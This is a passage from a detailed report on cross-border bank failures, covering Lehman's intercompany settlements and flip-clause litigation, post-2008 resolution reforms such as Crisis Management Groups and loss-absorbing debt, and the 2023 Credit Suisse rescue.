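Suppose Companies A and B belong to the same group and both fail. A has $40 million in cash, owes outside creditors $100 million and owes B another $100 million. B has $60 million in cash, owes outside creditors $100 million and owes A $50 million. If *a* is the fraction of its debts that A can pay, and *b* is the fraction that B can pay, then:

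a = (40 + 50b) / 200

b = (60 + 100a) / 150

A's official needs to know *b* to calculate *a*, and B's official needs to know *a* to calculate *b*. Solving the two equations together gives 36 per cent for A and 64 per cent for B. But this only works if both officials accept the debts between the companies. If they do not, the result can change a great deal:

| Treatment of the debts between A and B | A's outside creditors recover | B's outside creditors recover |
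|---|---|---|
| Both officials accept them in full | 36% | 64% |
| A court cuts B's claim on A from $100 million to $50 million | 45% | 55% |
| The officials set the debts off, so that A owes B $50 million | 27% | 73% |
| A court pools the two companies and cancels the debts | 50% | 50% |

Outside creditors receive $100 million in total in every row, because that is all the cash available. A dispute over the internal debts affects only how they divide it, and the fees for arguing come out of the same $100 million. Each official still has a duty to argue, since a concession by A's official would take money from A's creditors.

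Disputes also delay payments. Until the two officials agree, A's official can safely pay only 20 per cent of each debt, because the $40 million in hand might have to cover $200 million of debts. Lehman had hundreds of active companies, so officials had to solve many such equations with disputed numbers.

LBIE and LBHI had nearly equal claims against each other, so set-off would almost have cancelled them out. Without set-off, if LBIE had paid in full and LBHI only 21 cents on the dollar, LBIE would have paid $8.8 billion and received about $1.9 billion.

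### The 2011 plan and the settlements

Creditors of the American companies fought over whether to pool them (the last row of the table). LBHI had huge debts and relatively few assets, so its bondholders wanted pooling. The Ad Hoc Group of Lehman Brothers Creditors proposed it in its *Joint Substantively Consolidated Chapter 11 Plan* (December 2010). "Substantive consolidation" is the American term for treating several bankrupt companies as one. Even this plan had a separate class for the claims of Lehman Brothers Treasury, a Dutch company that had its own bankruptcy in the Netherlands.

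Creditors of the better-off subsidiaries had dealt with those specific companies and did not want to share their assets with the rest of the group's creditors. They responded in April 2011 with the Non-Consolidation Plan Proponents' *Disclosure Statement re Joint Chapter 11 Plan* (2011), which proposed keeping the companies separate and offered its own terms for settling their claims on each other.

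Both sides had a reasonable case. Lehman's managers had run the group as one business and moved cash between companies with little regard for legal boundaries, which was a reason to pool the companies' assets. But a bank that had signed a contract with a particular subsidiary, and perhaps checked its accounts, could fairly object to sharing that subsidiary's assets with everyone who had lent to the parent. A court might have taken years to settle the question, and appeals might have taken years more.

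LBHI's managers negotiated a compromise plan that kept the companies legally separate. Under it, some creditors with stronger positions, including many with guarantees from LBHI, gave part of their payments to LBHI's bondholders and certain other creditors of the parent. The plan also fixed the treatment of many claims between Lehman companies, and LBHI reached agreements with several foreign estates. Judge Peck confirmed the plan on 6 December 2011, and it took effect in March 2012. At the time, LBHI expected to distribute about $65 billion in total, with holders of its senior bonds receiving roughly 21 cents on the dollar.

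The plan did not cover LBI, which was in a separate proceeding for broker-dealers. LBI's trustee, James Giddens, needed his own agreements with LBHI and LBIE before he could pay customers in full. He announced both in February 2013, after more than four years of negotiations over hundreds of thousands of transactions. The estates' joint statement, published by Lehman Brothers (2013), gives the main terms:

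| | LBHI's agreement with LBI | LBIE's agreement with LBI |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims as a customer of LBI | $2.32 billion | About $7.5 billion for LBIE's clients and $500 million for LBIE itself |
| Accepted claims as an ordinary creditor of LBI | About $14 billion | $4 billion |
| Other terms | A further $240 million claim with priority, connected with tax disputes | LBI dropped its ordinary claim on LBIE |

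The $7.5 billion figure for the clients' cash and securities was based on prices from 19 September 2008, the day LBI entered liquidation. By November 2012 the same assets were worth about $8.4 billion and had earned about $600 million in income, which together make up the $9 billion that LBIE expected to return. Although nobody disputed what the clients had owned, the choice of valuation date alone changed the figure by about $900 million.

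Both agreements depended on LBI being able to pay its remaining customers in full. More than four years after the 2008 sale, LBI also had to set aside $777 million for claims that Barclays might make against LBIE over that sale.

Smaller estates were slow too. The Dutch company's plan became final only in spring 2013, when its creditors were still expecting their first payment, according to a notice in Global Insolvency's *Lehman Brothers*.

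### The flip clause: London and New York disagree

Negotiation could settle how much one company owed another, but it helped less when courts in two countries interpreted the same contract in opposite ways. This happened in the case of Perpetual Trustee, an Australian firm that held Lehman-arranged notes for investors.

The notes came from a programme called Dante. A company created for the purpose sold notes to investors, spent their money on safe securities, and entered into a swap with Lehman Brothers Special Financing (LBSF), an American subsidiary that dealt in derivatives. BNY Corporate Trustee Services, part of Bank of New York Mellon, held the securities as collateral for both LBSF and the investors. Normally LBSF would be paid first from the collateral when the swap ended, but a provision that lawyers call a flip clause put the investors first if the swap ended because LBSF had defaulted,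 for example by going bankrupt.

Suppose the collateral was worth $100 million, the investors were owed $100 million and LBSF was owed $60 million. Without the flip, LBSF would get $60 million and the investors would get $40 million. With it, the investors would get the full $100 million and LBSF would get nothing.

Perpetual sued BNY in London for the collateral. LBSF objected that English law does not let a company agree to give up its property on becoming insolvent. The High Court rejected this argument in July 2009, as did the Court of Appeal in November. The investors' money had paid for the securities, and LBSF's right to them had always depended on its not defaulting.

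In January 2010 Judge Peck reached the opposite conclusion. Under American bankruptcy law, a term that takes away a debtor's property because the debtor has filed for bankruptcy is generally unenforceable. An exception protects the right to end a swap, but Peck held that it did not cover a change in who was paid first. He also decided that LBHI's earlier filing was enough to protect LBSF, which had filed nearly three weeks later.

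BNY now faced legal trouble whichever side it paid. Paying the investors would defy an American court with power over its parent's home business, and paying LBSF would break its duties as a trustee under English law. Peck recognised the difficulty and did not order BNY to hand over the collateral, so BNY kept it while the parties looked for a solution. Late in 2010 LBSF and Perpetual settled on confidential terms. The settlement freed BNY from the dispute over Perpetual's notes, but it ended the appeal against Peck's decision.

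Other investors continued the English case. In *Belmont Park Investments v BNY Corporate Trustee Services* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld the clause because the parties had made a commercial deal in good faith and were not trying to evade insolvency law.

American courts later reached a different answer in a separate case. LBSF sued to recover about $1 billion that trustees had paid to investors under similar clauses in other deals. A different New York bankruptcy judge, Shelley Chapman, ruled against it in 2016. The federal appeals court in New York agreed in August 2020, almost twelve years after Lehman failed, and held that the exception for swaps did cover the order of payment. The courts in London and New York had then reached the same practical result for different legal reasons.

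The English judges ruled for Australian investors, and Peck applied a general protection for bankrupt companies that he thought covered LBSF, so neither court was simply favouring its own side. The protocol could not have prevented the conflict, because such agreements generally leave disputes about legal rights to the courts. BNY needed a single court whose decision both countries would accept, but none existed.

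### What creditors recovered and what it cost

Recoveries varied widely between the estates:

| Estate | Creditors or clients | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| LBIE | Ordinary creditors | In full, with interest |
| LBIE | Clients with securities at LBI | 110 per cent of the agreed value |
| LBI | Customers | In full |
| LBI | Ordinary creditors | Roughly 40 per cent |
| LBHI | Holders of senior bonds | More than 40 per cent, against a forecast of about 21 per cent in 2011 |

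The figures for LBIE are firm, but those for LBI's ordinary creditors and LBHI's bondholders are approximate. LBIE sold its $4 billion claim on LBI for about $1.7 billion, or some 42 cents on the dollar, which suggests that buyers expected a similar result for LBI.

LBHI's recovery has doubled since the 2011 forecast, partly because markets rose and managers could wait for better prices instead of selling in the crisis. This makes the losses from delay harder to estimate, because waiting hurt creditors who needed money in 2008 or sold their claims cheaply, but it also increased the amount the estates could distribute.

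Fees are the easiest cost to measure. PwC was thought to have charged more than £50 million for its first 14 weeks at LBIE, according to Accountancy Age's *PwC readies report on Lehman wind-down*, and The Independent put the total at more than £120 million by the first anniversary. By 2025 LBIE had paid its administrators and lawyers almost £1.6 billion, about 6 per cent of what the administrators recovered. LBHI's advisers in the United States charged more than $2 billion. But handling Lehman's failure under one court would also have required many accountants and lawyers, and nobody has reliably separated out the extra cost of dividing the work between countries.

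Estimates of the value that the collapse destroyed are much weaker. The best-known figure, a disputed $75 billion for LBHI's abrupt filing, reflects losses from the lack of preparation before the bankruptcy more than from the lack of coordination afterwards. The roughly £5 billion in interest that LBIE paid its creditors is firmer, but it compensated them for the delay and came from money that would mostly have gone to LBIE's shareholder.

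## Crisis Management Groups and the other reforms after 2008

When Lehman failed, no standing group of authorities had planned for its collapse, and few countries had legal powers to deal with a whole financial group at once. Governments tried to fix both problems over the next few years. In March 2010 a working group of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision made ten recommendations, including plans for the failure of large banks and a short delay before a failing bank's trading partners could terminate their contracts with it. In October 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, adopted an international standard with many of the same ideas. G20 leaders endorsed it in Cannes the following month.

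The current edition is the FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024). The FSB has not changed the document's twelve parts since 2011, but it has added annexes. Under the standard, each country should have an authority that can take control of a failing bank before it becomes insolvent, replace its managers and move its business to a buyer or a temporary bridge bank. The authority should also be able to impose losses on shareholders and creditors, so that taxpayers do not have to make the bank solvent again. Creditors can claim compensation if they receive less than they would have in an ordinary liquidation. FSB decisions have no legal force, so each country has to write these powers into its own law.

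### What a Crisis Management Group does

A Crisis Management Group (CMG) plans for the failure of one particular bank. According to the Key Attributes, it should include the supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities, finance ministries and deposit guarantee schemes of the home country and of every host country where the bank has operations that matter to its resolution. The home authority chairs the meetings.

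Membership is often narrower than this. The FSB's *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups* (2021), which draws on a survey of twelve jurisdictions, reports that CMGs generally include resolution authorities and supervisors, but only some include central banks, deposit insurers or finance ministries. Home authorities are responsible for planning how to involve their own finance ministries before a resolution. The officials most likely to decide whether public money goes abroad may therefore have had little part in planning the resolution.

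Every CMG meets at least once a year, and many meet in person for a full day. Members review the strategy for resolving the bank and look for obstacles. For example, they ask whether the bank could value its assets quickly, keep its access to clearing systems and find enough cash. The bank's managers usually present their progress and answer questions, and some CMGs then hold a session without them. Some home authorities write to the bank afterwards about what the members want it to work on. Senior officials from the home and main host countries are also supposed to review the strategy every year.

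By 2012, nearly all the financial firms that the FSB had designated as globally important in November 2011 had a CMG. The latest round of assessments covered 29 banks, according to the FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026).

Crisis Management Groups do not include every host country. The FSB's *Guidance on cooperation and information sharing with host authorities* (2015) describes membership as a balance between efficiency and inclusiveness, since a group with dozens of members would struggle to plan. But an excluded country may suffer serious harm if the local subsidiary fails, and its authority may learn little about the plan beforehand. By 2021 the home authorities of at least five of the banks had made separate arrangements with such countries, including regional groups and bilateral calls.

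### What the members promise each other

Each CMG should have an agreement specific to its bank that sets out what each authority does before and during a crisis, how they share information and how they keep it confidential. The agreement also covers practical matters such as secure websites and up-to-date contact lists, and can provide for members to rehearse a failure.

The members promise to inform and consult each other before taking crisis measures. The home authority also promises to warn the others promptly if the bank is in trouble, consider the effects of its decisions abroad and, where possible, coordinate a resolution of the whole group. Host authorities promise to work towards that resolution and not to pre-empt the home authority. But they keep the right to act alone if domestic stability requires it and the home authority has not acted effectively.

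Each host authority judges for itself whether the home authority is acting effectively. Under the standard, a host should give notice and consult before acting alone, but nobody in the CMG can overrule the host's decision. A regulator that kept its promise to wait while local depositors lost their money would have to answer to its own government, and probably its courts. A binding promise would have required governments to address who pays, a question they had avoided before 2008.

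A home authority may also find it hard to keep a promise of early warning. A host authority with two more days to prepare can help plan an orderly resolution, but it can also use those days to stop money leaving, and a home authority that suspects this has a reason to delay the call. Regular meetings may help, because the officials know each other and have discussed what each would do. In its 2021 paper, the FSB reported that most CMGs had signed agreements, but that the others had been able to meet and exchange information without one. Working relationships and advance preparation therefore seem to matter more than the signed text, much as they did for Lehman's protocol.

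### Plans, contracts and shared services

A CMG cannot force a host authority to wait, so the other reforms are meant to give host authorities better reasons to wait. Most of these reforms address a problem that arose in Lehman's collapse.

Lehman's managers had barely planned for bankruptcy. Now the home authority of each globally important bank leads work on a resolution plan, which the authorities should update at least once a year. The plan identifies the services that must continue, how to keep them going or close them down, the data the authorities will need, and how clients will get their property back quickly. If a bank's structure makes the plan unworkable, authorities should be able to force a change while the bank is still healthy.

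Host authorities may keep their own plans for the local business, but these must be as consistent as possible with the group's plan. Every globally important bank had a plan by 2021, but home authorities often shared only a high-level version with the Crisis Management Group. A host that has seen only this version cannot easily check whether the group's plan would work, and is likely to have more confidence in its own.

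Lehman's contracts were another weakness, because LBHI had guaranteed many of its subsidiaries' derivatives and its bankruptcy allowed trading partners to terminate them. The Key Attributes allow a resolution authority to block such terminations briefly, for example for up to two business days. If a bank enters resolution on a Friday evening, the authority could have until Tuesday to transfer the contracts to a sound company or restore the bank's capital. After that, a trading partner cannot terminate just because the bank entered resolution, provided the bank keeps meeting its obligations. If the bank misses a payment or fails to return collateral, the partner can terminate even during the two days.

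A pause under American law may not bind a Japanese company whose contract is governed by English law. The Basel Committee's working group had suggested that the industry develop standard contract terms for transfers of this kind. In 2014 eighteen large banks agreed, through ISDA, the derivatives trade association, to respect foreign pauses in their contracts with each other. Regulators later made large banks seek similar terms from many of their other trading partners. These agreements solved much of the legal problem by consent, without waiting for courts in each country to recognise foreign orders.

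Lehman's companies had also relied on each other for systems and staff, and the sale to Barclays disrupted these arrangements. Banks should now know which company provides each service, and have written agreements that stay in force if the bank fails and can be transferred to a buyer. The authorities also look for documents such as a draft transitional services agreement and an information pack for a potential buyer of the payments business.

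A resolution authority should be able to order other companies in the group to keep providing essential services. But the British authorities, for example, could not order a service company in New York to do so. They would have to rely on the contract or on American help, so this reform makes a London company less dependent on goodwill but not self-sufficient.

### Britain's special administration regime

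LBIE's administrators had to return client property under general insolvency law, which Parliament had not designed for investment firms. In February 2011 Britain introduced a special administration regime for such firms. An administrator appointed under it has three objectives: to return client assets as soon as reasonably practicable, to work promptly with the authorities, exchanges and clearing systems, and to rescue the firm or wind it up in the creditors' interests.

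The regime also changed how administrators divide client property. They can set a deadline for claims and then distribute assets without holding back large reserves for late claimants. If a pooled account holds too few securities to satisfy every owner, the owners share the shortfall in proportion to their holdings. With court approval, administrators can also bind clients to a distribution plan they never agreed to, which LBIE's administrators had no way to do.

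Britain first used the regime for the brokerage MF Global UK in October 2011. After an independent review by the lawyer Peter Bloxham, the government amended it in 2017 to make it easier to transfer clients' assets in bulk to another broker. The FSA separately barred firms from placing more than 20 per cent of their client money with banks in their own group, which would have ruled out a deposit as large as LBIE's at Lehman's German bank.

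The regime can speed up a British administrator's work, but it does not apply to a foreign custodian or another country's insolvency official. LBIE's administrators would still have had to negotiate with LBI's trustee for the client assets in New York.

### Loss-absorbing debt

Lehman's subsidiaries had lent their spare cash to their parent. Under the FSB's 2015 standard on total loss-absorbing capacity, the parent of a globally important bank lends its subsidiaries some of the money it raises by selling long-term bonds to investors. These loans rank behind the subsidiaries' debts to depositors and other ordinary creditors. If a subsidiary loses too much, the authorities can cancel the loan or convert it into shares.

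A bank's capital and long-term debt must together be at least 18 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a measure that gives more weight to riskier loans and investments. The parent must also place part of this protection against losses in each important foreign subsidiary, as shares and debt. The amount must be between 75 and 90 per cent of what the subsidiary would need if it were a separate global bank.

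The host authority chooses the percentage after consulting the home authority. The European Union chose 90 per cent for foreign-owned subsidiaries, and the American requirement for subsidiaries without their own resolution strategy works out at about 89 per cent. These choices are understandable, since the host country benefits from having the money within its borders while other countries lose some of the flexibility. The choices also suggest that authorities who have agreed to cooperate would still rather hold the resources themselves.

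### Single point of entry, with numbers

This debt lets authorities put only the parent into resolution, a strategy called single point of entry. Suppose a parent company owns one bank at home and one abroad. Each bank has assets of 100 and owes depositors and other outside creditors 90. The parent provides the other 10 at each bank, 4 in shares and 6 in loss-absorbing debt. It also keeps a reserve of 4, which brings its total assets to 24. Investors have lent it 15, and its shareholders' stake is worth the remaining 9.

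The foreign bank now loses 10:

| Step | Foreign bank's assets | Owed to outside creditors | Owed to the parent | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 100 | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| It loses 10 | 90 | 90 | 6 | −6 |
| The authorities cancel its debt to the parent | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| The parent puts in its reserve of 4 | 94 | 90 | 0 | 4 |

The foreign bank stays open with as much share capital as before. Its depositors have lost nothing, and the host authority does not need to start insolvency proceedings.

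The loss has passed to the parent. Its stake in the home bank is still worth 10 and its stake in the foreign bank is worth 4, so it has assets of 14 but owes investors 15. The home authority puts the parent into resolution, wipes out its shareholders and converts the investors' bonds into shares, a step known as bail-in. The old shareholders have lost 9 and the investors, who now own a group worth 14, have lost 1, so together they have absorbed the whole loss of 10.

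When the parent lent the foreign bank 6, the bank used the money to buy assets. Those assets are already in the host country, so the authorities can cancel the debt without anyone sending money across a border during the crisis. But the parent has to send the reserve of 4 after the losses appear, and the home authority might prefer to keep it for the home bank. The host authority therefore has to trust the home authority with 4, instead of with 10 if there were no loss-absorbing debt.

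With separate national proceedings, the result depends on who had lent the foreign bank the last 6. If outside lenders had provided it on the same terms as other creditors, the bank would have assets of 90 and debts of 96. In an ordinary insolvency, outside creditors would recover at most about 94 per cent. If closing the bank in a hurry destroyed another 10, they would recover 83 per cent, and LBIE's experience suggests that they could wait years for it. The parent would have lost only its 4 in shares and could stay solvent, but the group would have split.

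Multiple point of entry, a planned version of separate resolution, can work better. The foreign bank sells loss-absorbing bonds to its own investors, and the host authority imposes the losses on them. If those investors had lent the 6, they and the parent's shares would absorb the full 10 and ordinary creditors would be safe, although the bank would still need new capital. This approach suits groups with locally funded subsidiaries, such as HSBC, Santander and BBVA, much better than one as tightly integrated as Lehman.

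Neither strategy automatically gives a bank enough cash. In the example, cancelling the debt of 6 makes the foreign bank solvent again, but depositors could still withdraw 30 the next morning. Cancelling LBIE's debts to LBHI would not have solved LBIE's cash shortage either. Authorities using single point of entry therefore also need a lender, possibly a central bank, that is ready to provide the right currency as soon as the bank reopens.

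### Are local requirements ring-fencing in advance?

Some host authorities wanted more control than a CMG and a layer of debt could give them. Since July 2016, the Federal Reserve has required foreign banks with at least $50 billion of assets in American subsidiaries to put almost all of those subsidiaries under one American intermediate holding company. That company must meet largely the same capital and stress-test rules as an American bank. Branches can stay outside the company, and their assets do not count toward the threshold.

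The Federal Reserve had seen foreign banks borrow short-term in the United States to fund business abroad, then turn to it for large loans during the crisis. A single holding company also gives American officials one company to supervise and, if necessary, put into resolution, so they do not have to work out over a weekend how dozens of separate subsidiaries fit together.

European officials complained while the Americans were preparing the rule. Michel Barnier, then the EU commissioner for financial services, warned the Federal Reserve that other countries might respond with protectionist rules of their own. The EU later adopted a similar requirement for foreign groups with at least two banks or investment firms and €40 billion of assets in the EU. The EU may have acted partly in self-defence, but once one large host country had imposed such a rule, others had less reason to hold back.

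Critics call these requirements ring-fencing in advance, because they keep capital in one country before anyone knows where the losses will be. In the example above, if each host required 12 instead of 10, the parent would have no reserve. Each bank could absorb a loss of 12 on its own, but one that lost 14 could not pay its outside creditors in full, even though the group still had 12 in the other country. With 10 in each bank and a reserve of 4, the group could cover the whole 14.

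Supporters of local requirements answer that a reserve at the parent is useful only if it reaches the country that needs it. A host authority with enough local protection can wait while the home authority works, but one that depends on the parent's promise has to consider freezing assets immediately. On this view, local requirements replace a sudden and damaging freeze with a smaller cost that the bank can plan for. The argument is also more realistic about how host authorities behaved in 2008. But it justifies only enough local capital to reassure the host, and the host has little reason to stop there.

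Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England who led the FSB's work on resolution, thought that host authorities, too, should be able to order that a parent's loans to its local subsidiary be converted into equity, which would pass a local loss up to the parent. The home authority would then have to resolve the parent or risk losing the subsidiary. In either case, the host would have protected local creditors without first freezing assets. The host can be more patient because this protection does not depend on the home authority's goodwill.

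A nervous host authority could act too soon. Forcing a loss on the parent might bring down a group that could have recovered, and other hosts would then have a reason to convert their own subsidiaries' debts. The rules are meant to limit this risk by giving the home authority a say. In the United States, for example, the Federal Reserve can order a conversion if the holding company is failing and the home authority has not promptly objected after 24 hours' notice. If the home authority does object, US authorities can still begin putting the company into resolution, so an objection can delay a US takeover of the company but probably not prevent it.

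Tucker's argument may also apply to governments that host an AI developer's data centres. They might be more willing to leave a shared arrangement in place if they had some control over the local part, because they would not have to seize that part at the first sign of trouble.

### What recent reviews found

CMGs told the FSB that they were broadly satisfied with the amount of loss-absorbing debt, including the part in host countries, but were more concerned about using it. Bail-in requires authorities to cancel or convert bonds that investors hold in many countries, get foreign courts to recognise the decision, and comply with securities laws when they issue new shares. The FSB has set up a task force to deal with these problems. It also reports that some banks need to do more to keep services running, wind down derivatives and restructure after a resolution.

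Cash may be the weakest point. Banks have become better at estimating how much they would need, but authorities still struggle to get figures quickly enough in a crisis. Some banks can now report their liquidity in less than two days, but LBIE's directors had one night. Home and host authorities still have to settle what each would do if a bank ran short of a foreign currency. In 2026 the FSB is reviewing the public funds and central bank lending that members could use as a last resort.

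National powers still differ. China's and Singapore's bail-in powers exclude most senior debt, which ranks ahead of other bonds, and India's banking law does not extend its resolution powers to state-owned banks. The FSB relies largely on what governments report about their own laws, and warns that having a power does not mean an authority can use it effectively. Each home authority also assesses its own banks among the 29, although the CMGs discuss the assessments. A home authority wants hosts to believe that its bank's plan will work, so a host has good reason to test the conclusions itself.

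Authorities now do more of this testing. In 2021 most CMGs had not tested the playbooks, or step-by-step guides, that some were writing for their members. By 2025 many authorities had run exercises on cash, valuation and communication, and some had simulated a cross-border crisis. CMG members still wanted better coordination and faster data. Exercises can show that officials know whom to call and what to send, but not whether a regulator will leave money abroad during a real bank run.

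Host authorities outside the CMGs remain a problem. Few had used the process in the 2015 guidance for working out with the home authority how important a bank was to their country. In January 2026 the FSB added advice on these countries to its *Good practices for crisis management groups* (2026), though the paper still focuses on preparation rather than cooperation during a crisis. The FSB now wants authorities to consider time zones, among other factors, because the markets that open first may have to react before the home authority has explained its plan.

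The FSB thinks the remaining problems are mostly in implementing the standards, so it plans no major changes to them in 2026. It is, however, planning a strategic review of its work on crisis preparedness (FSB, 2026).

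## How the new arrangements worked in the failures of 2022 and 2023

Three international firms failed within five months of each other, and the authorities had prepared far more thoroughly for Credit Suisse than for the other two. Credit Suisse was a Swiss bank that the FSB had designated as globally important, and it had a CMG and a resolution plan. Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, had no CMG and had only recently come under American rules on planning for failure. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, so the new banking rules did not apply to it.

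Both banks failed in March 2023, at the start of the worst banking stress since the crisis that began in 2007, according to *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks.

| Firm | Who acted first | Who had warning | What authorities froze or cancelled | Who got their money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | Switzerland | The CMG, for about eight months | CHF 16 billion of the bank's riskiest bonds | Depositors and most bondholders in full, shareholders in small part |
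| Silicon Valley Bank | The United States | No standing group existed | Payments by the German branch, for a week | Depositors in the United States and Britain in full |
| FTX | Japan and the Bahamas, a day before the US filing | No standing group existed | Assets in Japan and the Bahamas | Japanese customers from February 2023, most others from February 2025 |

### Credit Suisse: eight months of preparation

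Credit Suisse had been in difficulty for years. In the summer of 2022 its home regulator, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), began holding intensive meetings of the bank's CMG. In the first half of October, as rumours of insolvency spread on social media, clients withdrew up to CHF 15 billion a day. The bank had about CHF 230 billion in cash and assets it could easily sell, and survived without borrowing from the central bank.

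The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) gives the fullest public account of what the CMG did next. FINMA planned a single point of entry resolution of the Swiss parent. It valued the bank in November and again in March, and went through the results with the other members. It also gave them English translations of its draft resolution order, because foreign authorities would have to recognise the order and English law governed some of the loss-absorbing bonds. FINMA had expected to need seven to ten days to carry out a resolution, and this work cut the time to five days.

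The crisis also showed that the CMG was missing two members. FINMA invited the SEC to join only in November 2022, although American investors held a significant share of the loss-absorbing bonds and Credit Suisse owned two American broker-dealers. The SEC then took some time to join because the commissioners themselves had to agree to the terms of the group's cooperation agreements. That November, FINMA also invited New York State's financial regulator, which had authority over the bank's New York branch. The absence of these two regulators could have mattered a great deal if the bank had collapsed in October.

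The second run began on Wednesday 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Credit Suisse had delayed its annual report, and a large shareholder had ruled out investing more. The bank also had to post more collateral with payment systems and clearing houses, which used up cash just as clients were leaving. The Swiss National Bank agreed to lend to it, and that evening the central bank and FINMA stated that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday FINMA had concluded that the bank could not go on because it was running out of cash, even though its capital was still above the legal minimum.

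### Why Switzerland chose the sale

On the Saturday morning FINMA sent near-final resolution documents to the CMG. If FINMA had used them, Credit Suisse's shareholders would have lost everything and more than CHF 50 billion of bonds would have become shares. The bank would have reopened on Monday with capital equal to about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, roughly three times the ratio it had reported at the end of 2022.

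On Sunday evening the Swiss government instead announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would buy Credit Suisse. An emergency decree removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the deal. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion. The government promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion, and the central bank offered two credit lines of up to CHF 100 billion each. FINMA cancelled all of Credit Suisse's Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which had a face value of about CHF 16 billion. Banks sell AT1 bonds on the understanding that investors may lose everything in a crisis.

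The Swiss authorities had rejected nationalisation early on, which left the sale and the resolution. They feared that imposing losses on so many bondholders, a week after several American banks had failed, would spread the panic. They also doubted that new capital would bring clients back, and even a bank with a 44 per cent capital ratio can run out of cash if its clients no longer trust it. A sale to UBS could put the bank under a stronger owner by Monday morning.

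American securities law added to the uncertainty. It treats converting a bond into a share as a sale of the share, so the bank must register the shares or qualify for an exemption. The SEC does not approve exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse would have had to rely on its lawyers' opinion that one applied. FINMA had worked out an approach it expected to comply, but the SEC's staff thought a bank would struggle to prepare the necessary disclosures over a weekend.

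Another reason was political. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, was unwilling to let Switzerland be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). If a resolution had gone badly, Switzerland would have borne much of the damage, while other countries would have learned from the attempt with little harm to themselves.

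The authorities could in principle have combined the two options by putting the parent into resolution and selling the bank to UBS. Shareholders would have lost everything, and ordinary bondholders might have lost something. But nobody had planned for this, because the authorities thought a bank of Credit Suisse's size was too complex to transfer whole. Yet they arranged a sale of the whole bank within days. The lack of a plan for a sale in resolution probably did more to spare shareholders and bondholders than any defect in the plan FINMA had prepared.

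### Did the preparation work?

The Financial Stability Board concluded that resolution was a workable alternative for Credit Suisse. Host authorities said they were ready to support it, but Swiss officials preferred another solution. Some of the preparation was still useful. The government could create the public credit line by emergency decree because officials had spent months drafting a law for one. Credit Suisse's foreign businesses stayed open, and UBS gave up the government's guarantee in August without having used it.

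The other reading is that governments spent more than a decade building a system to make investors pay for a failed bank, and the first government to need it for a global bank put public money at risk instead. Shareholders received CHF 3 billion, while holders of the AT1 bonds, who would normally rank ahead of them, got nothing. The fear of a wider panic is also open to question. Thirteen large investors told the FSB that market participants had mostly expected a resolution and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to that bank. An expert group reviewed the collapse for the Swiss government, and most of the people it interviewed thought the danger of a global crisis was considerably smaller than the finance ministry and the central bank did.

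The critics have the stronger argument about the plan, because creditors have little reason to expect losses under a plan that a government will not use in a real crisis. The FSB was also not a neutral judge, since it wrote the review in consultation with the authorities involved and its members approved the text. But the critics' argument does not apply to the CMG, which shared information for months, so that little surprised the host authorities.

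The cancelled bonds were an exception. Cancelling them unsettled investors in similar bonds elsewhere, and authorities including the Bank of England and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority issued statements to reassure them. The FSB recommended contacting more authorities outside the CMG before acting, particularly in countries whose markets open first.

The episode provides less evidence about ring-fencing. Switzerland had provided the cash and UBS had taken on the debts, so no host authority had to choose between its promises and its own creditors. The hosts' confidence in the unused plan is encouraging, but they risked nothing by expressing it afterwards.

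### Swiss inquiries, reforms and court cases

In its December 2023 report, FINMA asked for stronger powers, including the power to fine banks and hold individual managers responsible. A year later, a parliamentary inquiry put most of the blame on Credit Suisse's management, but criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements and the government for taking too long to create a public credit line.

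In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed that UBS should fund its investments in foreign subsidiaries entirely with its own capital. Suppose a Swiss parent has invested 10 in a foreign bank and borrowed 4 of it. If the foreign bank becomes worthless, the parent loses 10 but still owes the 4, so part of the loss falls on capital that was supporting its Swiss business. If the whole 10 had come from capital set aside for the investment, the parent could lose or sell the foreign bank without weakening the Swiss business. Host countries already require banks to hold capital inside their borders, and the proposal would protect the capital that supports the bank at home. UBS was still fighting the government over its capital requirements in October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*.

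Courts are still deciding whether parts of the rescue were lawful. In October 2025, after complaints from about 3,600 investors, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court annulled the cancellation of the AT1 bonds. It found that FINMA's order lacked a sufficient legal basis, as Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* explains. FINMA and UBS appealed, and the Federal Supreme Court suspended the ruling until it decides the case, so the bonds remain worthless.

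Foreign investors have had little success in their own courts. A group seeking about $370 million sued Switzerland in New York, but an appeals court dismissed the case in July 2026 because Switzerland was immune, having acted as a regulator (bluewin, *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*). Japanese investors have instead tried arbitration under an investment treaty, according to the Swiss broadcaster SRF (*US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab*).

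The Swiss government won a smaller dispute over pay. It had cancelled or cut outstanding bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of managers, by an average of CHF 68,000 each, and the Supreme Court upheld the cuts in a ruling published in October 2026. finanzen.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (2026) adds that Credit Suisse drew CHF 168 billion in emergency loans by the end of March 2023 and repaid all of it. The repayment did not restore the bonuses, because the court held that the law allowed the government to cancel them, not just postpone them.

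### Silicon Valley Bank: a subsidiary in London and a branch in Frankfurt

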